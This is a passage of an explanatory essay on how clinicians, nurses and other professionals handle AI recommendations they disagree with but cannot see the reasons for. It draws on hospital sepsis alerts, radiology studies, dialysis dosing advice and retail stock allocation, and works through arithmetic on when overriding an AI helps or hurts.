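# Working with AI that disagrees and cannot explain why: evidence from organisational decisions

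## What unexplained disagreement is and how much weight it deserves

Hospitals, banks, shops and courts use software that recommends decisions, all of which is now called AI, from short statistical scores to large neural networks. The software might estimate the risk that a patient has an infection or that a borrower will default, and a member of staff then decides whether to act on the estimate. Usually the person and the software agree, but sometimes a competent person looks at the same patient or file, reaches the opposite conclusion, and cannot find out why the software differs.

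In 2026 Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* described a dispute of this kind at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse on duty, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were not keeping up, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and told him to do it anyway. He refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. According to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the patient did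 receive fluids, but slowly. The hospital would not comment, and neither account establishes what the full dose would have done, so the only evidence that Hart was right is his own clinical reasoning and the physician's agreement with it.

An unexplained disagreement is a case in which the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own judgement and the person cannot find out why. Acting on the recommendation is adherence. Acting against it is an override, as Hart's refusal was. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, adhered. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* retells how she drew blood from a patient after a sepsis alert that she disagreed with, because she believed that an override needed a physician's approval and could bring disciplinary action if she was wrong. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said of such alerts. The test came back negative.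 UC Davis replied that its protocols recommend the blood test but do not require it. Some workplaces have a rule that cases on which two judgements differ go to a further person or panel, which is called arbitration and is the role the physician in Henderson played by chance.

Opacity is the user's practical inability to see the reasoning behind a particular output, and it has several causes. Some models are too complex for anyone to trace. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that turn photographs, text and figures into a single prediction. Large pre-trained models merge these inputs without first making a separate prediction from the photograph, so users can't look one up. But even a very simple model is just as opaque if its vendor keeps it secret. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts how, in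 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on 21 factors and added up the scores to predict who would violate parole. Anyone can follow that sum, but only if they have the list of factors.

Lack of time has the same effect as secrecy. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that even skilled professionals accept plausible but wrong outputs, especially when they lack the time or resources to evaluate them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also give an explanation that is not faithful, meaning that it does not describe what actually produced the output. These causes need different remedies. Publishing the formula ends the secrecy but does not help a nurse who has two minutes to read it.

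### Four outcomes

When a person and an AI disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. The person can keep their answer or switch to the AI's, and either choice can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The AI was right | The person was right |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows the AI | Correct adherence | Harmful adherence |
| The person overrides the AI | Harmful override | Corrective override |

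Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right (correct adherence) and overriding it when it is wrong (corrective override). People err in both directions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to harmful adherence. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, leads to harmful overrides.

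*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what a person observably does with its advice. Beebe relied on an alert that she did not trust. To judge whether reliance is justified, researchers therefore look at trust calibration, which is how closely people's reliance on a system matches how often it is right in the cases at hand.

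How often people follow an AI is a poor measure of how well they judge when to follow it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases. They are right every time if they override it only when it is wrong, but right in just 33.3% of cases if they override it only when it is right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids the problem by looking only at cases in which the user's first decision differed from the AI's, and counting switches to wrong advice separately from refusals of right advice.

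In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on a set of 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence, participants with one form of assistance adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would adopt both at the same rate. The 16-point gap shows that these participants had some ability to tell them apart, but they still took most of the bad advice.

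### A worked example

Suppose an AI is right in 85% of cases and a person in 80%, and their errors are independent, so an error by one does not change the chance of an error by the other. Both are right in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of cases. Only the AI is right in 0.85 × 0.20 = 17%, only the person is right in 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%, and both are wrong in the remaining 3%. They disagree in 17 + 12 = 29% of cases, and the AI is right in 17 of those 29, or about 59%.

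That is far below 85%, because most of the AI's correct answers come in the 68 cases out of 100 that the person also gets right, where the two don't disagree.

Always following the AI gives 85%, always ignoring it gives 80%, and tossing a coin over each dispute gives 82.5%. Picking the right side of every dispute would give 97%. That is the maximum because in the last 3% of cases the person and the AI agree on the wrong answer, so nothing prompts anyone to look again. Each corrective override adds one point to the 85% earned by always following the AI, and each harmful override subtracts one. A person who overrides the AI in ten of the 29 disputes and is right in seven of them scores 89%. If only four of the ten are right, the score is 83%, which is worse than following the AI throughout.

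Assuming that the errors are independent is generous, since a blurred scan is likely to be hard for both the person and the AI. In the second column below, both average accuracies are unchanged, but the errors tend to fall on the same cases.

| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 72 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 13 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 8 |
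| Both wrong | 3 | 7 |
| Disputed cases | 29 | 21 |
| Share of disputes in which the AI is right | 59% | 62% |
| Ceiling | 97% | 93% |

In both columns, the AI is right in five more of the disputed cases than the person, because this lead has to equal the gap between 85 and 80. If *a* and *p* are the average accuracies of the AI and the person, and *d* is the share of cases in dispute, then the AI is right in ½ + (*a* − *p*) / 2*d* of the disputes. With these two averages, *d* can lie anywhere from 5% to 35%. At 5%, the person also makes every error the AI makes, so the AI is right in every dispute and the person adds nothing. At 35%, they never err together, the AI is right in 57% of disputes, and someone who always chose correctly between them would reach 100% accuracy. A person in a dispute needs to know the AI's accuracy on the disputed cases, which an organisation can learn only by keeping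 a record of the disputes.

Overlapping errors also make agreement less reassuring. When the two agree, they are right 96% of the time if their errors are independent (68 of 71) and 91% if their errors overlap (72 of 79). People are not good at discounting agreement accordingly. Mishra and colleagues had 240 participants judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed both the photographs and the specifications. The AI was 75% accurate whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement carried no information. Participants still followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments conflict did not change their decisions.

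### Private information and the broken leg

The 59% in the example is an average over all disputes, and a person may know something that makes the current dispute unlike the average. The standard illustration comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. As Recht retells it, an actuarial table records that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the probability near zero, although the table, which doesn't include the injury, may be accurate about Fridays in general.

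The leg is private information, meaning something relevant that the person knows and the AI does not have. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that medical models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out much of what staff notice, such as how patients walk and answer questions. It is unclear whether Hart's catheter was private information in this sense. The software may have had the woman's kidney disease on file. It may even have been right about sepsis, in which case Hart was disputing only the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert. Input disclosure, which gives users a list of the information the AI took into account but not how it used it, would have shown whether the kidney disease was included.

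The worked example gives a rough idea of how strong private information has to be to outweigh the AI's disagreement. With independent errors, the disputes split 17 to 12 in the AI's favour. Suppose the person notices a sign that is three times as common in disputes where the AI is wrong as in disputes where it is right. The split becomes 17 to 36, and the AI's chance of being right drops from 59% to 32%. Any sign more than about 1.4 times as common (17 divided by 12) would be enough to favour the person. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 70%, again with independent errors, the AI is right in 89% of disputes, and the sign has to be more than eight times as common when the AI is wrong. So a bare disagreement with a slightly more accurate AI deserves little more weight than an even bet, and one relevant fact that the AI lacked can reasonably outweigh it. When the gap in accuracy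 is large, that fact has to be much stronger evidence that the AI is wrong.

Meehl granted that clinicians could spot such exceptions, but he insisted on counting how often they were right when they thought they had. The counts have long been unfavourable to clinicians. Recht cites a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues covering 136 predictions. Mechanical rules beat clinicians by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them and came within about five points in 48%. Clinicians did substantially better in fewer than 6%. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions and favoured statistical methods in 52%, clinicians in 10% and neither in 38%.

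Recht thinks the result is close to true by definition. Among past cases with identical data, the prediction with the best average score is the most common outcome, and a statistical rule will find it, provided that the future resembles the past. A clinician who departs from that prediction in some of these cases, with no further information about them, can only lower the average. The argument is sound, but it depends on Meehl's stipulation that the clinician and the formula work from the same data. It doesn't apply to a person who has seen the broken leg, because that person has information the formula lacks. The historical record is therefore a strong reason to distrust overrides based on a different feeling about the same facts, but a much weaker reason to distrust overrides based on a new fact.

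### When a person and an AI do better together

Complementarity, sometimes called synergy, means that a person and an AI together decide better than either would alone. In the worked example, that would mean beating 85%. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences between groups as Hedges' *g*, which uses standard deviations so that different kinds of experiment can be compared. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but the combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23).

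Those experiments predate today's models, and their results varied greatly, so the averages are best read as a record of earlier systems. The results are more informative when split by relative skill. Where people were better than the AI on their own, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so by the arithmetic above, harmful overrides outnumbered corrective ones by four in every hundred reviews. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better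 at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, but the meta-analysis did not test this directly.

Adding explanations made no significant difference in the pooled results, which suggests that opacity is not the whole problem. Later work is more mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence on visual reasoning puzzles but made them no more accurate than the prediction alone did. On law-school admission questions, however, people who saw a language model's explanations agreed most often with its correct answers and recovered most often from its wrong ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a fact-checking assistant on claims about which the AI was unsure. Only one format helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and that format showed them just its search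 results and the evidence it had gathered. The evidence may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong, so this result supports showing people material they can judge for themselves more than it supports explaining a verdict.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved when complementarity occurs, assuming that the person never abandons an answer on which both agree. If the AI is more accurate, it occurs exactly when more than half of the person's overrides are correct; if the person is more accurate, it occurs exactly when more than half of the adherences are correct. Their proof generalises the add-one, subtract-one arithmetic of the worked example. They also cite a 2025 theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, which shows that a rule for settling disputes based only on the two overall accuracies cannot in general produce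 complementarity, so the rule also needs information about the individual case.

They then checked seven sets of clinical decisions in which clinicians judged alone, saw an AI's answer, and then decided. The last column below is calculated from the counts they report.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Overrides that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
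| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Bowel lesions, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Complementarity appeared in the last three and failed in the first four, where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and most overrides were wrong. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Their counts don't fit that explanation well. The knee MRI data, whose averages are close to those of the worked example, contain 507 disputes. The radiologists overrode the AI in 440 of them, and 238 of those overrides were harmful. Harmful adherence occurred only 21 times. The overrides were right 46% of the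 time, slightly better than the 44% the radiologists would have achieved by overriding in every dispute. In the other three failures, too, clinicians overrode the AI in at least two-thirds of disputes.

Seven data sets are limited evidence, and five of them used a simulated AI. In all three successes, the clinicians were already more accurate than the AI. This matches the older meta-analysis but leaves open whether people can learn to override a more accurate AI well. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from fewer than 300 decisions. It would have been slightly larger if the clinicians had kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed, because changing those answers corrected ten shared errors but spoiled sixteen correct ones.

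Any workplace could run the same count if it recorded the person's judgement before the advice appeared, then the advice, the final decision and the correct answer. The correct answer is hard to get. Staff can learn from outcome feedback, meaning information on how their past decisions turned out, but it covers only the course they took. The woman in Henderson never received the full dose of fluids, so no record will contain its effect on her.

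## Radiologists and three diagnostic tools that gave no reasons

Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from medical images, faced unexplained disagreements with AI throughout the day at one large US teaching hospital. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied the hospital, which they call Urbanside, in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in three departments, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists often reasoned aloud because they taught students as they worked, so the researchers could hear what a doctor thought before and after the AI's result appeared.

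Each department had its own AI tool. One searched chest scans for signs of lung cancer, one searched mammograms for breast cancer, and one estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. All three used neural networks, had strong published results and gave an answer without a reason. In each department, the radiologist formed an opinion before looking at the AI's result, and the two differed in most of the cases the researchers watched. Only the lung radiologists regularly let the result affect their diagnosis.

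### Lung nodules

A chest radiologist searches CT scans, which are stacks of cross-sections through the chest, for nodules. These are small growths that almost everyone has and that are occasionally cancer. A nodule appears as a small white circle, but so do blood vessels and bits of bone, and a single scan can contain hundreds of harmless circles. Some nodules lie behind ribs, where they are hard to see. The radiologists worried most about mistaking normal tissue for a nodule and about missing a nodule. They found it easier to judge whether a nodule was likely to be cancer, because there are fairly explicit criteria for that.

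The radiologist first searched the scan alone, scrolling quickly through slices five millimetres thick and then more slowly through one-millimetre slices. When she saw a white circle, she checked the neighbouring slices to see whether it continued, as a blood vessel would, or stopped abruptly, as a nodule would. An earlier scan could settle whether a nodule was cancerous. One doctor, called Dr J in the study, measured a nodule at three millimetres, found that it had been the same size five years before, and concluded that it was benign.

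She then clicked an icon and the tool drew its own circles on the scan. Sometimes it left out a nodule that she had found. More often it circled places that she had passed over, and nothing on the screen explained why. Lebovitz and colleagues use the term "AI interrogation practices" for what the lung radiologists did next, by which they mean the ways in which experts relate their own claims to the AI's. The sequence was roughly this:

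1. She went to the circled spot, enlarged it and scrolled back and forth through the surrounding slices.
2. She changed the contrast to examine the spot's size, shape and density.
3. She opened any earlier scans to see whether the spot had changed.
4. She compared what she had found with her first opinion, and then rejected the circle, accepted it or revised her diagnosis to take in part of both.

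Dr T, for example, checked three circles he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Dr F checked two and recognised both as normal bone protruding into the picture.

Despite its name, this procedure does not involve interrogating the AI. Dr T never learned why the tool had circled those three spots, but he found out, as far as the scan allowed, whether they were nodules. He could do this because each circle marked a possible nodule in a particular place, and the scan held plenty of evidence about that place that did not come from the tool. He could therefore make his decision without understanding the tool's reasons.

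The checks added work to an already heavy day. "It's worth the extra time in my mind," Dr F said. When the tool failed one afternoon, Dr V messaged a technician, then phoned, and put the patient's scan aside while she waited. She wrote her report without the AI's result only after learning the service was down.

This kind of checking works better when the tool draws an extra circle than when it leaves one out. The radiologists were reassured when the tool found nothing, and Dr W felt "very comfortable" reporting a clear lung if neither doctor nor tool had found a nodule. But agreement is less reassuring when both are prone to miss the same nodules, and a nodule behind two ribs may be hard for either to detect.

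### Mammograms

The breast radiologists each read the images of more than 100 patients a day, spending under three minutes on each patient. An early cancer can be a faint white speck in largely white tissue, and Dr C compared the search to looking for "a snowball in a snowstorm". Deciding whether a speck was malignant was harder. The radiologists weighed its size, edges and density alongside earlier images, family history and genetic risk, and colleagues often disagreed about the same spot.

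After the first reading, the radiologist clicked to show the tool's marks on the mammogram: a star for a suspected mass, a triangle for calcification (tiny flecks of calcium, which can be an early sign of cancer) and a plus sign for both. As in the lung department, most disagreements concerned extra marks, but the breast radiologists looked briefly at the marked spot and moved on, usually because they had already seen it and judged it harmless. Dr L said of the marks, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." Dr C could not tell why the tool had marked some calcifications and left others that looked identical.

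The radiologists also kept to their own judgement when the tool left an area unmarked. Dr I explained that nobody could cancel a biopsy of a worrying area because the tool had not marked it. This caution is understandable, since a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary test, but it meant the tool could never spare a patient a test. In one case, a radiologist had called a woman back for more images because of an area the tool had not marked. A week later, Dr L examined the new images and judged the area benign. Callbacks often ended this way, so some may have been avoidable. The tool may also have left real cancers unmarked, but the researchers had no long-term health records to check this.

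### Bone age

When a child's growth or puberty is delayed, doctors may want to know how mature the skeleton is before they prescribe growth hormone. A paediatric radiologist compares one X-ray of the hand and wrist with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. She picks the closest image and looks up whether that bone age is normal for the child. The radiologists at Urbanside saw this as simple pattern matching, and they were enthusiastic when the department acquired a tool for it in 2018.

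The tool added an age, such as 6 years 4 months, and a verdict of normal or abnormal to the draft report. Its age estimate roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. Dr D put one boy between 8 and 9 years, then saw that the tool had put him between 9 and 10, closer to 10. She went back to the X-ray and the textbook to look for the reason, found nothing new and kept her own answer.

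Dr D tried to check the result but had little to check it with. A circle on a lung image directs the doctor to one place, whereas a bone age sums up the whole hand, and experts weigh its parts differently. Dr R relied on the fingers because the wrist bones vary more. Dr D and a colleague once argued over whether the tool took the wrist into account, and neither knew. The textbook has no image between 11 and 12, so no one could check an age of 11 years 8 months against it. The hospital had not installed the available software that would have shown which parts of the X-ray most influenced the tool's answer. That software might have settled whether the tool used the wrist, but not how much the wrist should count.

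The tool often disagreed with specialists despite its good published record, perhaps partly because the published studies used a coarser measure. They reported that the tool matched radiologists in over 95% of test cases on whether a bone age was normal or abnormal. A doctor and a tool whose estimates differ by a year can still agree on that, and the treatment would then probably be the same too.

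### Why only one department used the results

Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference between departments to the interrogation practices. They suggest three possible reasons why the lung radiologists developed these practices and the others did not: how far the tool could reduce the doctor's uncertainty, how much time she had, and how rich her images were. They found no significant differences between departments in attitudes to AI, and senior and junior doctors used the tools in similar ways.

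| | Lung nodules | Mammograms | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's uncertainty before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Lower |
| Evidence available for checking | CT slices, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Eight images, earlier mammograms, medical records | One X-ray and a textbook |
| Workload | Heavy | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight a day, among 40–50 other diagnoses |
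| Time since the tool arrived | Several years | Several years | About a year |
| Most common disagreement | Extra marks | Extra marks | A different age |
| AI's result used in the diagnosis | Regularly | Rarely | Rarely |

Lack of time could explain why the breast radiologists ignored their tool, but it doesn't fit the bone-age department, where Dr D took the time to look again and gained nothing from it. Having too little to look at could explain the bone-age case, where there was a single X-ray. But the breast radiologists had a great deal of evidence and still did not use it to check the marks. The two departments therefore probably ignored their tools for different reasons.

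In the breast department, false alarms may have mattered more than opacity. Lung nodules are common, so an extra circle on a lung scan has a fair chance of marking a real one, but few of the women who have a mammogram have cancer. As an invented example, suppose that five of 1,000 women have cancer and the radiologist finds four of them unaided. The tool marks all five cancers, along with harmless spots in 300 healthy women that the radiologist has already dismissed. It now disagrees with her about 301 women, and she is wrong about one of them. At 100 patients a day, she would face about 30 disputes a day for two working weeks to find one missed cancer. If a proper check took a minute, the checks would take about five hours in total, which a hospital might think worthwhile. A radiologist with under three minutes per patient may still find this impossible, and after years of false alarms she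 may stop expecting to find anything. The study does not report how often either tool's extra marks were right.

False alarms also make cause and effect unclear. The lung radiologists may have valued the tool because they checked its circles, or they may have checked the circles because earlier checks had proved useful. Dr V's explanation was that "every now and then it picks up something real". The three departments differ in too many respects to show which account is correct, and Lebovitz and colleagues call for more research on why some professionals interrogate AI results and others do not.

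The study also could not establish who was right. The lung radiologists felt more certain after their checks, but they might have been adopting the tool's mistakes with more confidence, as the researchers acknowledge. The breast radiologists might have been right to dismiss nearly everything. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the other two departments as cases of "unengaged augmentation" and argue that this comes close to automation, because the doctors either ignored the AI or accepted its answer without thought. However, in almost all the cases they describe, the doctors ignored the AI and were therefore working without it.

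### What radiologists do with a probability

To find out who is right, researchers need cases with an agreed answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients and asked how likely it was that each patient had various conditions. The AI, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, gave a probability for each condition but no reason. Unlike the lung tool at Urbanside, it did not direct the radiologist to any particular spot.

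The radiologists saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) or both. The AI used only the image, so the history was private information in the sense of the previous section. Some participants read 60 cases in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the cases. This allowed a comparison of how the same doctor judged the same patient with and without the AI. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with five experienced chest specialists. A medical condition counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%.

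By that measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own probabilities towards the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was very confident or they had been unsure, and fell when the AI was uncertain or they had been confident. The clinical history did improve their accuracy, though some of that gain may be due to the scoring, because the five specialists had read the same history and the AI had not.

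Agarwal and colleagues trace the lost benefit to two errors, which they describe with a formula for how a person combines two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its output is among patients who have the condition than among those who don't. It has to be calculated for patients who look the same to the doctor, so that it measures what the AI adds to her own reading. A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and her own opinion (*d*). The radiologists' *b* was lower than their *d*, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also wrongly treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

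An invented case shows how the errors interact. A radiologist thinks a patient has an 80% chance of fluid around the lungs, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI's output is four times as common in patients with fluid as in patients without it. If the output were independent evidence, she should multiply her odds by four, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. But suppose the AI is mostly reacting to a shadow she has already noticed, and among patients with such a shadow, its output is only 1.25 times as common in those with fluid as in those without. The correct odds are then 5 to 1, or 83%. If she treats the AI as independent but gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by two and gets 8 to 1, or 89%. She has underweighted the AI and is still too confident. She would have been closer to the correct answer if she had ignored the AI and stayed at 80%.

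Advice from an accurate AI can make a doctor's decisions worse if the doctor forgets that the AI's information overlaps with their own, because they may then change their judgement a lot on very little new information. Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight can't make decisions worse on its own, because the doctor still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. People in forecasting experiments have a related habit of giving an algorithm's advice much the same weight in every case.

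Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's probability and the cost of a radiologist's time. In most cases the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen its answer. A radiologist with the AI's help was rarely the best choice, but would have been far more often if the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. The calculation leaves out arbitration, which some breast screening programmes use.

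The experiment tested an older generation of AI. It ran from January to May 2022, according to one of its two registrations, Agarwal's *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and used a classifier from 2019. A better classifier would change the figures, but not necessarily the way doctors combine its answer with their own. The radiologists made these errors even though they had read about the AI's performance, looked at 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test before they started.

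### Dosing advice in dialysis clinics

Preti's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare Organizations*, analyses a much larger set of decisions from ordinary clinical work. It examines how nephrologists (kidney specialists) responded to AI advice on treating anaemia in dialysis patients. These patients often have too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, which leaves them exhausted. Drugs called ESAs raise haemoglobin, but too much of it increases the risk of death. The guidelines at the time set a target of 10 to 12 grams per decilitre.

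After each monthly blood test, the software simulated the patient's haemoglobin at different doses, scored the results against the guideline target and recommended the dose with the highest score. The doctor could accept the recommendation, reject it or leave it unanswered. Preti began with about 1.5 million recommendations from more than ten countries and kept 584,379 after removing unreliable records. Most of the removed records carried doctors' identifiers that appeared more than 200 times a month, so each was probably shared by several people. The final sample covers 1,066 doctors in 170 clinics. They accepted 55.3% of the recommendations, rejected 41.4% and left 3.2% unanswered.

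Acceptance was below 50% for patients with haemoglobin under 12, where the doctor usually has some discretion over the dose. It rose above 90% once haemoglobin was clearly over 12, where the guidelines advise against the drug and the software nearly always did too. Preti estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

| Recommendation | Change in the chance of acceptance |
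|---|---|
| No drug, haemoglobin above target (follows the guidelines) | +23 percentage points |
| No drug, haemoglobin below target (contradicts the guidelines) | −37 percentage points |
| Keep the previous dose | +30 percentage points |

The baseline for the first two figures is a recommendation to give the drug when haemoglobin is on target, and the baseline for the third is recommendations to change the dose. The second figure comes from only 222 cases because the software rarely contradicted a clear guideline.

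Preti suggests that doctors accept advice they can justify by some other means. They could defend the software's dose if the guidelines supported it or the patient was already taking it. On this reading, the nephrologists resemble the lung radiologists, who also used an AI's answer once they had other support for it. But the lung radiologists looked for that support in new evidence about the patient, so they could discover that they had been wrong. A doctor who accepts only what the guidelines or last month's prescription already support will seldom learn anything from the software. One sign of more flexible judgement was that doctors resisted a recommended increase much less when haemoglobin was below target than when it was on target.

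Differences between clinics accounted for about 20% of the variation in acceptance, and differences between individual doctors for only 9%, which suggests that local habits and protocols influence the decision more than personal temperament does.

Nobody recorded what dose the doctor had in mind before the recommendation appeared, so the 55.3% figure mixes doctors who changed their minds to follow the advice with doctors who already agreed with it. A doctor who accepts advice to stop a drug that the guidelines already say to stop would most likely have stopped it anyway. The figure is therefore little evidence of how doctors settle real disputes. The analysis also does not measure whether the doctor or the software was right. Earlier studies found that patients did better where clinics used the software, but this correlation cannot show that any particular rejection was a mistake.

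### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors in all three departments at Urbanside formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result, as regulatory guidelines prescribed for the lung and breast tools. The idea is that people find it hard to judge a case afresh once they have seen the AI's answer. But only one department made use of the results, so deciding first does not by itself lead doctors to engage with an AI.

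Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment with 199 participants. They compared ordinary displays, which showed the AI's recommendation and an explanation immediately, with three designs meant to make people think. One made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance, meaning people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

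A later test suggests that deciding first makes people resist good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The sample was small, but the clinicians in the previous section's data sets had also judged alone first, and they overrode even the more accurate AIs in most disagreements.

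The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also had a group of radiologists who read 50 cases without the AI and then read the same cases again with it. The researchers included this group to compare a doctor's two answers without relying on her having forgotten the case, but with this group they could not separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look. Across their designs, they found no sign that the order of the readings affected accuracy.

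Extra overrides can easily do more harm than good. In the previous section's worked example, deciding first could lead the person to override the AI in ten more of the 29 disputes. If she chose those ten no better than at random, she would avoid about four errors and make about six new ones.

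## Advice with and without visible reasons at a fashion company and a lender

The radiologists could not see why their tools disagreed with them. Researchers have tested whether seeing an AI's reasons helps people tell if it has picked up something new or made a mistake, at a fashion company, in lending and in several large online experiments. Visible reasons sometimes made people follow the advice less and sometimes more, but rarely made them better at separating good advice from bad. The clearest exceptions come from lending.

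### Two models for allocating stock at Tapestry

Tapestry is a New York fashion company that owned Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman at the time of the study. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Sending too few causes a stockout, where the shop runs out and loses sales, while sending too many leaves the shop with goods that another shop could have sold. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that recommended these quantities.

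In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown reports that for half of their decisions, the allocators received a recommendation from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and for the other half, one from a machine-learning model. A machine-learning model finds patterns in past data instead of applying a rule written by a person. This one used 16 weeks of data and took account of sales promotions and holidays. Both algorithms produced recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' own first judgement.

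Suppose a shop sold 6, 8 and 16 handbags in the past three weeks, and the weighted average gives these weeks weights of one-sixth, one-third and one-half. The recommendation is 1 + 2.7 + 8, or about 12 bags. An allocator who had expected to send 8 can redo the sum and see that last week's 16 pushed the number up. If the machine-learning model also recommends 12, the allocator can't check it this way because there is no short sum to redo.

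The allocators accepted the unreadable model's recommendations more often and made better decisions with it. When they overruled the readable model, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue. DeStefano and colleagues limit the finding to cases where the allocators felt very uncertain.

To find out why, they held 31 interviews with 14 employees: two developers, two managers and ten people who made the allocation decisions. They propose two mechanisms, the first of which they call "overconfident troubleshooting". When the readable model made a surprising recommendation, allocators looked for its cause. They then made up a story that connected the model's inputs with its output, and the story often persuaded them to overrule the model. In the invented case, the allocator might remember a window display last week, decide that it explained the 16 sales, and send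 8 bags. She could be right, but almost any busy week includes something that could explain the sales away, and an allocator who finds such a story easily may not ask how often her stories turn out to be true.

The other mechanism is "social proofing". The allocators could not examine the unreadable model's reasoning, but they knew that respected colleagues who did the same job had helped to develop and test it, so they relied on those colleagues' judgement.

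### What else differed between the two models

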